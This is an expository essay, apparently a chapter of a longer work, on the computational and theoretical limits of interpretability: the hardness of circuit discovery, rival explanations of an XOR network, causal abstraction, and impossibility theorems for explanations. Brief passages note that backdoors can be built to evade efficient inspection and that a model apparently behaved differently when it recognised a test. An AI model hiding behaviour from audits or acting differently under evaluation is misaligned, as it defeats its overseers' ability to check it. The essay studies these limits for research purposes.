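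The blog Noetic Engines uses the theorem against Amodei's hope for an "MRI for AI". It argues that the theorem applies to large networks capable of universal computation, and that a fully predictable artificial general intelligence is therefore provably impossible.

The theorem does not apply to a network of fixed size with inputs of limited length, because someone could in principle try every input. It also does not apply to a model that reads back its own text, if the model has a limited context and always picks the most likely token. Such a model has a finite number of possible contexts, so it must either stop or return to an earlier context and repeat itself forever. A program can determine which, though the search could take extremely long.

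The theorem may apply once a model has unlimited external memory, for example because it can write files and read them back. If the whole system can then carry out any computation, no method can determine for every input whether the system will ever take a particular action. Noetic Engines is right about that case. But questions about what the system does within a fixed number of steps, such as a million, remain decidable, since anyone can run it for that long and check. The theorem also doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that only prints "no" will never print "yes".

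*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) gives a more exact boundary for transformer encoders, treated here as networks that read a text and accept or reject it. For some classes of encoder, no algorithm can decide whether a given encoder accepts at least one text. Limiting the text's length makes the question decidable for every class, though still hard. For one class, fixed-precision arithmetic makes it decidable without a length limit, but the search may be enormous.

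### How a network can contain a logic puzzle

For a fixed network, the important measure is how the work of finding a circuit grows with the network's size. Computer scientists call a method efficient if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size n, such as n². For n = 300, n² is 90,000, while 2ⁿ, which grows exponentially, has 91 digits.

The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check. The standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false makes a formula true:

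(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (A or not B or not C)

Anyone can check that this formula is true when A is true and B and C are false. Finding such a choice is harder, because each extra variable doubles the number of combinations. A problem is NP-hard if a computer can quickly translate every problem in NP into it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP itself. An efficient method for any NP-hard problem would therefore give an efficient method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it, and the hardness results here depend on that belief.

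Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, translated satisfiability into a question about a ReLU network. Write true as 1 and false as 0, so that "not A" is 1 − A. For a bracket with the three terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

This is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 otherwise. The final layer adds up the results, so the formula above becomes a network with three ReLU units that outputs 3 only when all three brackets are true. The inputs (1, 0, 0) give 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, while (1, 0, 1) give 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 because every term in the second bracket is false. Anyone who could efficiently tell whether such a network can reach its maximum output could solve every satisfiability problem efficiently.

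A real network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1, so the translation needs extra units to exclude them. The expression Katz and colleagues give for this also allows ½. An easy fix is to require that ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) equal ½, which, for x from 0 to 1, is true only when x is 0 or 1.

Verification means proving that a network has some property on a whole range of inputs. It is hard even for very simple networks, because satisfiability problems can be translated into verification problems. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that verification is hard even for networks with one layer. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) shows that it is also hard for networks with only ReLU activations.

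The difficulty comes from the ReLU units. Each unit is either on and passes its input through, or off and returns zero. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is a linear formula, which standard methods can check quickly. But the networks that Katz and colleagues verified had 300 ReLU units, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, on-off patterns. Checking them all at a billion patterns a second would take about 10⁸¹ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, which is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds.

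### Explaining a single decision

Finding explanations is difficult in the same way. Suppose a model approves or rejects loans based on yes-or-no answers on a form. An applicant might ask for the fewest answers that would have to change to reverse the decision. Another might ask for the smallest *sufficient reason*, the shortest list of answers that guarantees the decision regardless of the other answers. A regulator might ask how many ways of completing a partly filled form lead to approval.

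Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how hard these questions are for three kinds of model. These include decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees, and linear models, which add up points for each answer and compare the total with a threshold.

| Question | Decision diagram | Linear model | ReLU network |
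|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that reverse the decision | Efficient | Efficient | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Efficient | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this list a sufficient reason? | Efficient | Efficient | coNP-complete |
| How many completions lead to approval? | Efficient | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For a coNP problem, a "no" answer is quick to check, here by showing one completed form that gets a different decision. #P is the class for counting solutions. Σ₂ᵖ problems have two stages, here finding a list of answers on the form and checking that every way of completing the rest gives the same decision. Researchers believe Σ₂ᵖ problems are harder than NP problems and would remain difficult even with an instant satisfiability solver.

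The table supports the common view that neural networks are harder to explain than simpler models, but it also shows the limits of measuring interpretability this way. A linear model adds up points, which is about as transparent as a model can be, yet the counting question is as hard for it as for a network. The smallest sufficient reason is hard to find even for a decision diagram. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that computational complexity is the right definition of interpretability.

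### Finding the smallest circuit

The loan questions are about the input, while a circuit is part of the network. In 2024, Adolfi and colleagues defined a *sufficient* circuit as a set of neurons that still gives the network's answer when all the other neurons are removed. A circuit is locally sufficient if this holds for one given input, and globally sufficient if it holds for every possible input.

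Finding the smallest sufficient circuit is provably NP-hard in both cases. One proof starts from the problem of finding k people who are all friends with each other. The corresponding network has as many neurons as people and friendships combined, plus two. If k is 4, the group has six friendships, so the network has a sufficient circuit of 4 + 6 + 2 = 12 neurons exactly when such a group exists.

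Accepting a slightly larger circuit does not remove the difficulty. Suppose an efficient method always came within five neurons of the smallest circuit. If we joined six copies of a puzzle into one network, the method would leave at most five surplus neurons, so at least one copy would have none and would be solved exactly. Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out methods that can get within any chosen percentage of the smallest size, given more computing time, and three kinds of method that are allowed to fail occasionally. Their proofs do not rule out a method that always finds a circuit at most twice as large as necessary.

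Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, extended the analysis to many other questions that researchers ask about circuits. These are some of the results for networks made of MLP layers:

| Task | For given inputs | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit below a given size | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
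| Find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the answer | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a small set of neurons that produces another input's answer when given that input's activations | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a small set that includes a neuron from every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Decide whether the answer survives removing any k neurons from a chosen group | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
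| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | Efficient | Open |
| Find neurons that fire on one set of inputs but not on another | Efficient | Open |

None of the five kinds of approximation makes the first four tasks tractable. Looking only for small circuits in shallow networks doesn't either. There are about 3 × 10³³ ways to choose ten neurons out of 10,000, and under a second standard conjecture no method can avoid this kind of growth in every case. The fifth task becomes manageable for given inputs if the chosen group is small. A group of 20 neurons has only about a million subsets to remove and test.

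A locally sufficient circuit, which explains the network's answer on one input, is easy to check by running it on that input. Checking a globally sufficient circuit, which is supposed to explain every answer, is another hard verification problem. The comparison with prime factors, which are hard to find but easy to check, therefore holds only for locally sufficient circuits.

The easiest task in the table is finding the neurons that fire on, for example, pictures of cats and not on other pictures. Much of the work on single neurons relies on this task, and a computer can do it just by running the network on the pictures and comparing activations. In recent years, researchers have labeled neurons much faster than they have worked out how neurons combine, which fits this result.

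### Settling for less than the smallest

Sufficient circuits can be "small" in several senses. Suppose a network answers "yes" if its neurons' contributions add up to at least 3, and that on some input neurons A, B and C contribute 3, 2 and 1. The circuit {B, C} is *minimal*, because removing either neuron changes the answer, but {A} is smaller and also sufficient. A circuit is *quasi-minimal* if it contains at least one neuron whose removal is known to change the answer. {A, B} is quasi-minimal because of A, even though B is superfluous.

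A quasi-minimal circuit for a given input is quick to find. The search puts all the neurons in some order and keeps only the first half. If the answer is still right, it tries keeping fewer; if the answer is wrong, it tries keeping more. Repeated halving leads to a point where adding one neuron changes the answer from wrong to right. For a million neurons, this takes about 20 tests. But the circuit may contain many superfluous neurons, and it isn't guaranteed to work on other inputs.

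Adolfi and colleagues use this to explain the mixed record of a popular automatic method, which removes parts of a network one at a time whenever the effect on behaviour is small. Because the method is efficient, it is unlikely to find minimal circuits reliably, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. These can look like good explanations on the inputs a researcher tried but fail on others.

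### Hard proofs and easy instances

NP-hardness describes the worst case. The network in the friendship proof is hard because it was built from a hard puzzle, and gradient descent may never produce anything like it. Satisfiability is also NP-complete, yet engineers routinely solve very large formulas from chip designs because those formulas have a structure that solvers can exploit.

Katz and colleagues found something similar in trained networks. They studied 45 prototype networks for a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Their program, Reluplex, proved that 42 of these networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. The proofs took less than eight hours altogether and split the problem into on and off cases about 52,000 times, far fewer than 10⁹⁰. Often, fixing about a tenth of the units determined all the others.

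Success depended on the method as well as the network. Reluplex solved each of eight simpler problems in at most 93 seconds, while two general-purpose solvers solved none of them within four hours per problem. But Reluplex ran out of time on four of the 45 networks for one property and on the only network tested for another. Its arithmetic also had rounding errors, so even the successful proofs weren't strictly guaranteed.

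Researchers can now combine verification with the search for circuits. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used α,β-CROWN, which they describe as the leading verifier. They put a network and a candidate circuit side by side, gave both the same input z, and asked the verifier to prove

‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in a small region around chosen images

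Their search starts with the whole network and removes a part only if the verifier can still prove this without it. Each part was a single neuron for the handwritten digits and a filter for the other images. A filter is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different places. For comparison, they ran the same search but checked the outputs only on sampled images.

| Images | Average size, sampled search | Sampled circuits that hold across the region | Average size, proven search | Average time, proven search |
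|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampled search took less than a second, but most of its circuits stopped matching the network somewhere in the region. This is a strong argument against trusting a circuit just because it works on a handful of examples. The proven circuits were only slightly larger, so a guarantee doesn't have to make an explanation much longer.

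Hadad and colleagues could sometimes even prove that a circuit was the smallest possible, although finding such a circuit is intractable in general. Removing parts one at a time can miss smaller circuits. If two neurons contribute +2 and −2, for example, removing either changes the output, but removing both does not. The team therefore looked for *blocking sets*, groups of parts from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. If {A} and {B, C} are blocking sets, every faithful circuit contains A and at least one of B and C, so it has at least two parts. This reasoning requires a definition of faithfulness under which adding parts to a faithful circuit always leaves it faithful, and the team identified conditions that ensure this. In some runs, the circuit they had found was exactly as small as the blocking sets allowed.

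The networks were small vision models of the kind used in verification competitions, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification is still limited for state-of-the-art models. The compact proofs for small transformers and the error bounds for GPT-2's sparse autoencoders have also covered only small models or single layers. A small region around a photograph is much easier to describe than the set of all messages a hostile user might send.

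### Who chooses the network

Nobody has proved that trained networks are easy to interpret. Adolfi and colleagues accept that some may have a helpful internal structure, but think the evidence so far is against this, because existing methods disagree and often find unfaithful circuits. That evidence is weaker than the proofs, because poor methods would also disagree on an easy problem. Similarly, the general-purpose solvers failed on problems that Reluplex solved in seconds.

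The worst case matters more when somebody wants the network to be hard to inspect. A person planting a backdoor can look for a network on which the usual methods fail, so the success of those methods on ordinary models is weak evidence that they would work on the backdoored one. Cryptographers have shown, under standard assumptions, that a network can contain hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection will find.

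Developers can also choose a network that is easier to analyse, such as OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers or the autoencoder that Ladner and Althoff retrained. An auditor who receives someone else's finished model has no such choice, and may not know whether the person who trained it wanted the audit to succeed.

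## XOR networks: when several explanations fit equally well

The proofs about circuits address how hard it is to find one. In a very small network, a computer can try every possible circuit, but it may find thousands of explanations that pass the usual tests equally well.

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and the assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense. If they are not, two researchers could study the same network and reach incompatible conclusions without either making a mistake. The clock and the pizza, by contrast, were two different networks.

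### Two correct accounts of one network

Méloux and colleagues' main example is XOR, short for "exclusive or". It is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The blog post *Paper Spotlight* (2025) illustrates the problem with an XOR network that anyone can check by hand. It has three hidden neurons and an output neuron y. Each acts as a switch that gives 1 if its sum is positive and 0 if it is negative:

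h₁ = switch(x₁ − ½)

h₂ = switch(x₂ − ½)

h₃ = switch(x₁ + x₂ − 1½)

y = switch(h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ − ½)

In the post, a professor asks two students how the network works. Alice looks at h₁ − h₃, which is 1 when only x₁ is on, and h₂ − h₃, which is 1 when only x₂ is on. She concludes that the output neuron computes OR, because it is on if either of her signals is. Bob looks at 1 − h₃, which is 1 unless both inputs are on, and h₁ + h₂ − h₃, which is 1 when at least one input is on. He concludes that the output neuron computes AND, because it is on only if both of his signals are.

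| x₁, x₂ | h₁, h₂, h₃ | Alice: only x₁ | Alice: only x₂ | Bob: not both | Bob: at least one | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both accounts give the right answer for every input, so a stronger test has to involve the network's internal signals. Researchers often use an *interchange intervention*, the same kind of swap that replaced Texas with California in Haiku. They run the network on one input, copy in the value that a signal had on a second input, and check whether the output matches what the proposed algorithm gives after the same swap. The share of input pairs that pass is the interchange intervention accuracy. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs.

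Alice and Bob each copy a signal from the run on (1, 0) into the run on (1, 1), where the output is 0. Alice changes "only x₁" from 0 to 1 and predicts 1 OR 0 = 1. Bob changes "not both" from 0 to 1 and predicts 1 AND 1 = 1. Both can make their change with the same edit to the hidden neurons, from (1, 1, 1) to (1, 0, 0), and the output does become 1.

Both accounts also pass every other swap, because the sum inside the output neuron can be written in either student's terms:

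h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ − ½ = (only x₁) + (only x₂) − ½ = (not both) + (at least one) − 1½

Alice's and Bob's accounts each score 100%. With signals of 0 or 1, Alice's version computes OR, since it is positive when at least one of her signals is 1, while Bob's computes AND, since it is positive only when both of his are 1.

*Paper Spotlight* concludes that the existence of a true mechanism is subjective, but the example does not prove this. Both students use mixtures of neurons as signals. Someone who counted only single neurons as signals would reject both accounts and describe the network as adding the inputs and subtracting 2 if both are on. But if the superposition hypothesis is right, networks store information in mixtures, so researchers cannot simply rule mixtures out.

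### Every explanation of a small network

A single neuron can also have several interpretations. Méloux and colleagues trained an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each and searched it for explanations in both orders that interpretability researchers use.

In the circuit-first order, the computer finds every circuit that gives the right answers without the rest of the network. For each circuit, it then tries to assign a logic gate to every neuron. The assignments must be consistent, which means that running the network and then translating its activations into 0s and 1s gives the same result as translating first and then applying the gates.

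In the algorithm-first order, the researchers choose a formula for XOR, such as Bob's, and the computer looks for neurons that could hold the formula's intermediate steps. A match between steps and neurons counts only if it scores 100% on the swap test.

| Search order | What passed |
|---|---|
| Circuit first | 85 circuits, with 535.8 interpretations each on average |
| Algorithm first | 159 minimal mappings, covering both of the algorithms tried |

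That makes more than 45,000 explanations of a network with seven neurons. Part of the reason is that some combinations of activations never occur. In another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues could read one first-layer neuron as "not both" and another as "neither". "Not both" is never false while "neither" is true, because both inputs would have to be on and off at once. A neuron in the next layer could therefore be computing the OR of these two neurons or copying "not both", since the results differ only for that combination. An intervention could create the combination and distinguish the two explanations, but the consistency test doesn't require one.

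The algorithm-first search uses interventions but still found four formulas, out of 56 candidates, that fitted this second network. All four are versions of Bob's account. Two differ only in whether a neuron's high activation counts as 1 or 0, and the other two include the "at least one" check twice. The raw counts therefore overstate how much the explanations differ about the algorithm, although the explanations still differ about which neurons carry out which step.

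As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first figures are too low because that search skipped the larger circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

By contrast, training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates. Adding more gates after that did not change the number significantly. This matters for language models, which have to use the same neurons for a huge number of tasks, but an experiment with three-neuron layers can't show how large the effect would be in them.

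Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network on a harder task, telling handwritten 0s from 1s. They could not search the whole network, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, so the explanation was still not unique.

### When the map does the work

The swap test belongs to a theory called *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some map translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables such that changing a variable has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. Like Alice and Bob, most researchers allow only linear maps, which use weighted sums of activations, although the theory doesn't require this.

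Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the test is empty. For the kind of swap that researchers normally use, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that satisfies five assumptions:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of text.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
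- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network does the task correctly.

In outline, the second assumption lets the map identify exactly which input the network received. The map can then compute the value the algorithm's variable should have, whether or not the network ever computes it. The third assumption guarantees that, after a swap, some activations produce the output the algorithm predicts, and the map can select them. The map then solves the task itself and uses the network as little more than a lookup table.

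The assumptions are fairly mild, but they don't always hold. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second if the arithmetic is exact, but real computers round their numbers. The third can fail when a language model's final layer is too narrow to make each token the most likely one for some input.

Their experiments suggest that the problem doesn't depend on the fifth assumption. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which represented the order of the names. With a small neural network as a flexible map, the algorithm matched Pythia language models of every size tested almost perfectly, even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. Linear maps were more informative, because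 their scores rose roughly in step with the model's ability during training.

However, the flexible map's accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that were not in the map's training data. The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples.

Linear maps avoid the theorem, but would miss anything that the network stores in a more complicated way. They also don't guarantee a unique answer, as Alice and Bob show, or even a sensible one. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which linear maps link causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable that a researcher is looking for. The paper also reports that, with a more flexible kind of map, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

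### Choosing among explanations

One response is to require more of an explanation than a good score. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation's steps to match the activations at each layer. They believe that a network contains one explanation for researchers to extract. But a readable explanation consists of variables such as "at least one", so someone still has to choose how to translate activations into variables, and that choice is what allowed several explanations to fit equally well.

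In *Evaluating Explanations*, the same two researchers list criteria for choosing between rival explanations. They give most weight to simplicity, to success on data that were not available when someone devised the explanation, and to being hard to vary. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit to it would raise

log(accuracy of E) − (complexity of E)

where accuracy is the probability that E gives to the observed data. Alice's and Bob's accounts are both perfectly accurate, so the first term is zero and only complexity can separate them. If AND, OR and NOT each count as one gate, Bob needs four gates and Alice five, and Bob wins. If "not both" and "this one but not that one" also count as single gates, as in Méloux and colleagues' circuit-first search, each needs three. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that choosing the right measure of simplicity is an open question. Méloux and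 colleagues doubt that simplicity will be enough, and ask whether one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

Testing on new data can't help with XOR, which has only four inputs, but it would count against a map that fails on new names. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses this kind of test to answer Sutter and colleagues. The paper accepts the theorem and agrees that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, but denies that every such match is a good explanation. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two answers are the same. If the child has learned the general method, it should also work when arrows replace the faces. A map that does all the computation itself gives no reason to expect this.

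There is some evidence that ordinary explanations do better. The paper cites Huang and colleagues (2025), who used only linear maps to find a language model's internal variables. These variables helped predict how the model would behave on altered versions of a task, such as a question about prices with the currency changed.

Another response is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which assume different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. The comparison fits Alice's and Bob's explanations, which agree on all four inputs. It is less reassuring for a language model, because two explanations that agree on every prompt tested may disagree on the next one.

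### How often real models have rival explanations

Later research has started to measure the problem in real language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined groups of neurons that appeared to produce a model's answer to a question, and tested every subset of each group in models from three families. More than one subset could be enough to produce the answer, and this was more common when the model was unsure than when it was confident. Results from the toy networks may therefore overstate the problem for clear-cut behaviour.

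The answer also depends on the threshold researchers choose. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) defines the circuit as the smallest set of components whose swaps succeed more often than a chosen threshold. With the threshold at 95%, one language model's circuit grew from two attention heads to three and shrank back to two during the second half of training. A small change in the success rate near the threshold can therefore look like a change of mechanism. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects to all-or-nothing criteria for a similar reason and proposes measuring distances between computations instead.

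Some disagreements between explanations may disappear when circuits are described more abstractly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a study that followed circuits in Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. Individual components changed, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Models also have backup attention heads that take over when researchers remove the main ones, and this redundancy alone can make several circuits sufficient for the same behavior. In such cases, researchers could agree on the algorithm even if they disagree about which components implement it.

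Méloux and colleagues note that papers in the field routinely refer to "the circuit" for a behaviour. Passing the usual tests doesn't show that a circuit is the only one that fits, or whether the network really contains a particular variable. For example, Alice thinks the XOR network has a signal for "only x₁", but Bob can explain the network without one.

Prediction and control depend much less on having a single explanation. Both students know the network's output on every input and what will happen if someone sets its hidden neurons to (1, 0, 0). Similarly, subtracting the test-recognition direction from Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its behaviour, and that result holds even if a better description of the direction exists. But a different description could lead to different predictions about the same edit's effects elsewhere.

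## Limits on short explanations: what the impossibility theorems prove

Having several correct explanations helps only if at least one is short enough to read. Alice and Bob could each describe the XOR network in a sentence, but a network that stores millions of unrelated facts may have no short description. Several recent papers claim that such limits apply to AI in general.

### The length of the shortest program

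These papers measure the simplicity of a function g by its Kolmogorov complexity, written K(g), which is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes g. For a string of characters, it is the length of the shortest program that prints the string. The string "01" repeated a million times has two million characters, but a one-line program can print it. Most strings cannot be shortened much, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one in 1,000 strings of n bits can be shortened by more than 10 bits.

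Changing the programming language changes K by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. No method can compute K for every function. The size of a compressed file, like those used in compression bounds on generalisation, gives only an upper limit on K.

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to K. The modular addition network has about 230,000 weights, or over 7 million bits at 32 bits each, but the program (a + b) % 113 gives all the same answers, though the network's exact output scores are more complicated. So a theorem about complex models applies to a large network only if the function the network computes is complex.

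### What a shorter explanation must get wrong

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function g that imitates the model f. The paper's complexity gap theorem says that if

K(g) < K(f) − c

for a certain fixed constant c, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose g agreed with f on every input. Then they would be the same function, and the shortest program for g would also compute f. K(f) would be no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

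The theorem is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definition and guarantees only that an explanation simpler than the model is wrong on at least one input. Suppose a model approves or rejects forms with 40 yes-or-no questions, which people can fill in about 1.1 trillion ways. The model follows a one-line rule except on 1,000 forms picked at random. Listing those exceptions takes about 31,000 bits, so the model is far more complex than the rule, and the rule must be wrong somewhere. However, it is wrong on only about one form in a billion. That makes it an excellent explanation if the exceptions are accidents, but if somebody planted them and kept the list, the rule leaves out what a safety auditor needs to know.

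Rao also argues that some functions cannot be explained even approximately. A random function of 20 yes-or-no inputs has about a million unrelated answers. According to the paper, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This claim is too strong, because an explanation that stores 60% of the answers and gives "no" for the rest will be wrong on about half of the remaining 40%, or 20% of the inputs. The counting argument in the proof works only for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length. That limit would still apply to a network that had memorised random labels, but a network trained on real data has patterns to learn.

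For functions that change gradually, Rao divides the input space into small cells and stores one value per cell. The number of cells grows roughly as (L/δ)^d, where L is the function's steepest slope, δ is the allowed error and d is the number of inputs. If L/δ is 10, two inputs need about 100 cells and ten inputs need about 10 billion. The hardest functions need explanations that grow this fast, but a constant function, which also counts as gradual, needs only a single number to explain it completely.

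### Scoring the parts of an input

Other theorems are about particular methods, such as feature attribution, which scores each part of an input for its contribution to the output. Here a "feature" is something like an applicant's income or a pixel, not a direction inside the network. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that satisfy two axioms:

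- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for a chosen baseline, such as the training data or an all-black image.
- *Linearity*: if the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

Two of the most popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, satisfy both axioms. These reasonable-sounding axioms do not guarantee that people can use the scores to answer their questions. Suppose two models score loan applications by income alone. The baseline income is 20,000, and the applicant earns 50,000.

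| Income | 20,000 | 45,000 | 50,000 | 55,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's output | 40 | 57 | 60 | 63 |
| Model B's output | 40 | 63 | 60 | 57 |

Linearity gives every other feature a score of zero, so completeness requires income's score to equal the whole difference, 60 − 40 = +20, in both models. A slightly higher income would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B, and the score cannot show which model is in use.

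Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen for any two local behaviours a user might want to tell apart. Consider any test that uses only the attribution scores to choose between them. Its accuracy on each kind of model, measured on the least favourable model of that kind, satisfies

accuracy on the first kind + accuracy on the second kind ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1. The proof assumes that the baseline includes something outside the range of changes being considered, and that the class of models is flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way farther away, as ReLU networks can.

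This is a worst-case result, so the team also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested how well explanation methods could predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images they were no better than guessing.

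The theorem does not cover linear models, for which the scores are reliable, or very small changes, for which the slope of the output is a reliable guide to whether a feature matters. Anyone who can run the model repeatedly can also test a feature directly by changing it and watching the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that about 20,000 runs would detect a model's sensitivity to a group of ten features over 90% of the time with no false alarms, if the output cannot change too abruptly. The Texas swap in Haiku was also a direct test, so the theorem does not count against it.

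*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit for strongly correlated features, such as salary and total income. Models that predict equally well can rely on either one, so a ranking that is faithful to each model will change from model to model. Therefore, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Averaging over many models makes the scores stable but leaves features within a correlated group unranked.

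### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, make the much broader claim that four conditions cannot all hold: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful. An explanation is completely faithful in their sense if a fixed program could use it to calculate the probability of every output to any precision.

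Their theorem is an inequality. Let C(y|x) be the length of the shortest program that produces the answer y from the prompt x, and let Q(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to y. Leaving out a constant and a logarithmic term,

(length of the explanation in bits) + log₂(1/Q(y|x)) ≥ C(y|x)

The proof turns the explanation into a program for y. The explanation gives the probability of every possible answer, so a standard code can pick out y with about log₂(1/Q(y|x)) more bits. The explanation and these extra bits together produce y, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest program that produces y. For example, if that program has 4,000 bits and the model gives y a probability of 1 in 2^1,000, the explanation needs at least about 3,000 bits.

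The inequality is a theorem, but the conclusion about interpretability depends on further premises. Suzuki and Wang use shortness as a stand-in for interpretability, because people can't understand an explanation they don't have time to read. A person reading nonstop gets through about 4 billion bits a year, so a model with 7 billion weights of 8 bits each would take 14 years to read. This rules out the raw weights as an explanation, but the minimum length set by the inequality is usually far shorter. A reply of 300 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes less than 4,700 bits to write out, so C(y|x) can't be much larger than that. The theorem therefore never requires the explanation for one prompt to be much longer than the answer, which here is about a paragraph.

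The theorem gives a large number only when it is applied to many prompts together, such as a million questions about unrelated facts. A completely faithful explanation then has to contain the facts that the model has learned. Ordinary unpredictability in the answers doesn't make the explanation longer, because it adds equally to log₂(1/Q) and to C. The explanation has to grow only with information that the model can predict but no short program could supply.

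Suzuki and Wang prove that there can be an arbitrarily large amount of such information, but their example is an environment where the right answer is always the same incompressible string. A perfect model outputs the string, and a completely faithful explanation has to include it. This explanation would be long but not hard to understand, like a telephone directory.

They also acknowledge that there is little hope of calculating the average of C(y|x) for a real task. They hypothesize that it is large for language, and point out in support that nobody could generate text well before large models. Even if the hypothesis is right, the theorem applies only to completely faithful explanations, and they leave partly faithful ones to future work. They recommend explaining only the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for a particular use, which is close to what Nanda's team already does.

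### Are the valuable abilities the unexplainable ones?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, goes further, with a philosophical argument instead of a theorem. Cheng argues that if a language model could be fully explained, a set of human-readable rules would describe everything it does. Those rules would amount to an expert system, a kind of program that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing down "if–then" rules. Because expert systems turned out to be much weaker than language models, Cheng concludes that the rules cannot capture everything the model can do, and that the valuable abilities are exactly the ones they leave out.

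The appeal to history is the weak step in the argument. Expert systems failed when people had to write the rules from what specialists could tell them, which is weak evidence about rules extracted from a trained network. The code that runs a language model, together with its weights, is already a finite set of rules with all the model's abilities. It is unreadable because of its length, so the argument needs a proof that no much shorter set would do, which the failure of expert systems does not provide. Such rules exist in at least one small case, since the Python translations of Astra's Breakout network matched its moves in every state tested.

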